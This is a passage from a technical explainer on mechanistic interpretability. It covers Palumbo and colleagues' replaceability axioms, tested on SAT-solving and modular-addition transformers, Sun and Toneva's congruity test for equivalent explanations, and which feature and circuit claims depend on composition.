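| Prefix replaceability | The network's output, and its output when the explanation replaces the first i components |
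| Component replaceability | The network's output, and its output when the explanation replaces only component i |

Each axiom has an error rate, the share of inputs on which the two sides differ. With an error of zero, component equivalence says that

αᵢ(tᵢ(v)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(v))

for every state v that the network reaches before component i. This is the square of the homomorphism equation again, with a layer of the network in place of a grammatical rule.

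The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on every input, so measuring each step's error separately isn't enough.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained to decide whether any assignment of truth values makes all ten clauses of a formula true. Each formula had up to five variables, and each clause joined two variables or negated variables with "or". The model was right 99.76% of the time.

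According to their explanation, the first block reads the clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons respond to whether the formula is true in particular rows of its truth table, and the output layer produces "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. They described the neurons in two ways. The simple version lists rows for each neuron and predicts that the neuron will be active if the formula is true in any of them. The detailed version uses decision trees, which can also represent rows that reduce a neuron's activity.

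| Part of the explanation | Wrong internal state | Changed output |
|---|---|---|
| First block | Below 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, simple version | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Neurons, detailed version | 18.2% | 1.3% |

These figures are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals. The prefix and component axioms gave the same results for these parts. The simple version is much worse at predicting which neurons are active, but replacing the neurons with it changes the output less. The less accurate description of the network's internal state would therefore score better on a test that measured only outputs.

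The results also depend on how the tester converts symbols back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but they set active neurons to 2 when replacing their activations. Without this amplification, the share of changed outputs rose to 13.5% for the simple version and 24.9% for the detailed one.

If either explanation were exact, each neuron's behaviour would depend only on the truth table, so equivalent formulas would always activate the same neurons. The network is thus a rare trained example of something like the truth-table encoder. But it covers only five variables, and even the detailed explanation mispredicts at least one neuron on up to 18% of formulas.

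The second case study tested a known explanation of a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Neel Nanda and others proposed that the network turns the numbers into sines and cosines, combines them using trigonometric identities, and picks the answer with the highest total. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches on their test inputs, which puts the error below 0.04%.

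That result depends on what counts as a match at the middle step. They treated two states as equal if both had the same effects on everything that followed. When they compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the error was 100%. They acknowledge that the looser standard limits how much can be learned from the axioms about the network's internal workings.

The translations need limits too, because an unrestricted α could look up the predicted state for each input, as an unrestricted alignment map can. Palumbo and colleagues used simple translations, such as finding the most similar stored clause vector or checking whether a neuron exceeds a threshold.

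### When two explanations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, much as logicians define equivalence between formulas. Sun and Toneva aim to determine whether two models work the same way without first having to explain either.

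Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate the answer from samples. They make altered versions of each model by changing parts outside its circuit for the task, which shouldn't affect how it solves the task. They then check whether two versions of the first model have more similar representations than a version of the first and a version of the second, and repeat the comparison with two versions of the second model. They measure similarity by how well a linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's.

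If the models share an explanation, and the versions are a fair sample of its implementations, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and the models' score, called congruity, is 1. If versions of the same model are always more similar to each other than to versions of a different model, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on models with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and derived 100 transformers from each. Congruity was high between models that used the same program. It averaged 0.43 between models that used different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting models and counting models.

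They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of continuing a sentence with the right name. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families.

This agrees with the earlier research, but models in the same family also share training data and many design choices, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed. A stronger test would use otherwise similar models with different algorithms, such as the permutation trackers that Li and colleagues studied.

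Sun and Toneva also prove bounds on the distance between two explanations, which is the furthest that any implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. In simplified notation, the bounds are

(D − s) / (L + 1) ≤ distance ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + D + s + 2ω

D is the measured difference between the two models' representations. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same explanation. The term s combines the difference between the models' outputs with the error in translating linearly between each layer's representation and the output. L limits how much a change in a circuit can change the representation, and ω is the error from measuring implementations through their representations.

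Suppose D is 0.5, s is 0.1, L is 1 and ω is 0. The distance between the explanations is then at least 0.2, so they can't be equivalent. If D is 0 and each κ is 1, the upper bound is 2.1, so the explanations could be far apart even though the representations match perfectly.

A difference in representations can therefore rule out equivalence if s is small, but similar representations can confirm equivalence only if each explanation is specific enough that all its implementations are close together. Sun and Toneva describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient, but this holds only up to these extra terms. The definition also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Under Sutter and colleagues' theorem, unrestricted maps would make nearly all correct explanations of a task equivalent.

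### Which claims depend on composition

Researchers make many kinds of claim about features and circuits, and not all of them assume that the parts combine in an orderly way.

| Claim | What it assumes about composition |
|---|---|
| This feature is usually active on text about pigs | Nothing |
| Removing this feature from this prompt changes the answer | Nothing |
| The mammal feature is off, so the text isn't about a mammal | Specific features don't absorb general ones |
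| "Yellow shovel" activates the features of "yellow" and "shovel" | Sets of active features combine by union |
| These ten features together produce the answer | Their effects add up, or the interactions are known |
| The model solves the task in these steps | The steps match the network separately and in sequence |
| A small model's explanation also applies to a larger one | The two models have equivalent explanations |

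The first two claims would still hold even if every test of composition failed, because they concern one feature under stated conditions. But the second claim can't safely be generalised to other prompts. In the example with scores of 0, 2, 3 and 9, removing feature 1 lowers the score by 2 if feature 2 is absent and by 6 if it is present.

The claim about the mammal feature implies that a monitor that tracks only one general feature may miss the cases for which the SAE has a more specific feature, even though the model represents them clearly. It would be safer to track the specific features too, or to train a probe on the whole representation.

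None of these SAE experiments tested whether logically equivalent sentences activate the same features. Ma and colleagues used tasks such as copying names and recalling facts, Bolik and colleagues added adjectives, and Karvonen and colleagues used spelling to measure absorption. A direct test could compare the features for "The plan is not both safe and legal", "The plan is unsafe or illegal", and "The plan is legal but not safe". Combined by a fixed rule, the features should give the first two sentences the same truth conditions and the third different ones.
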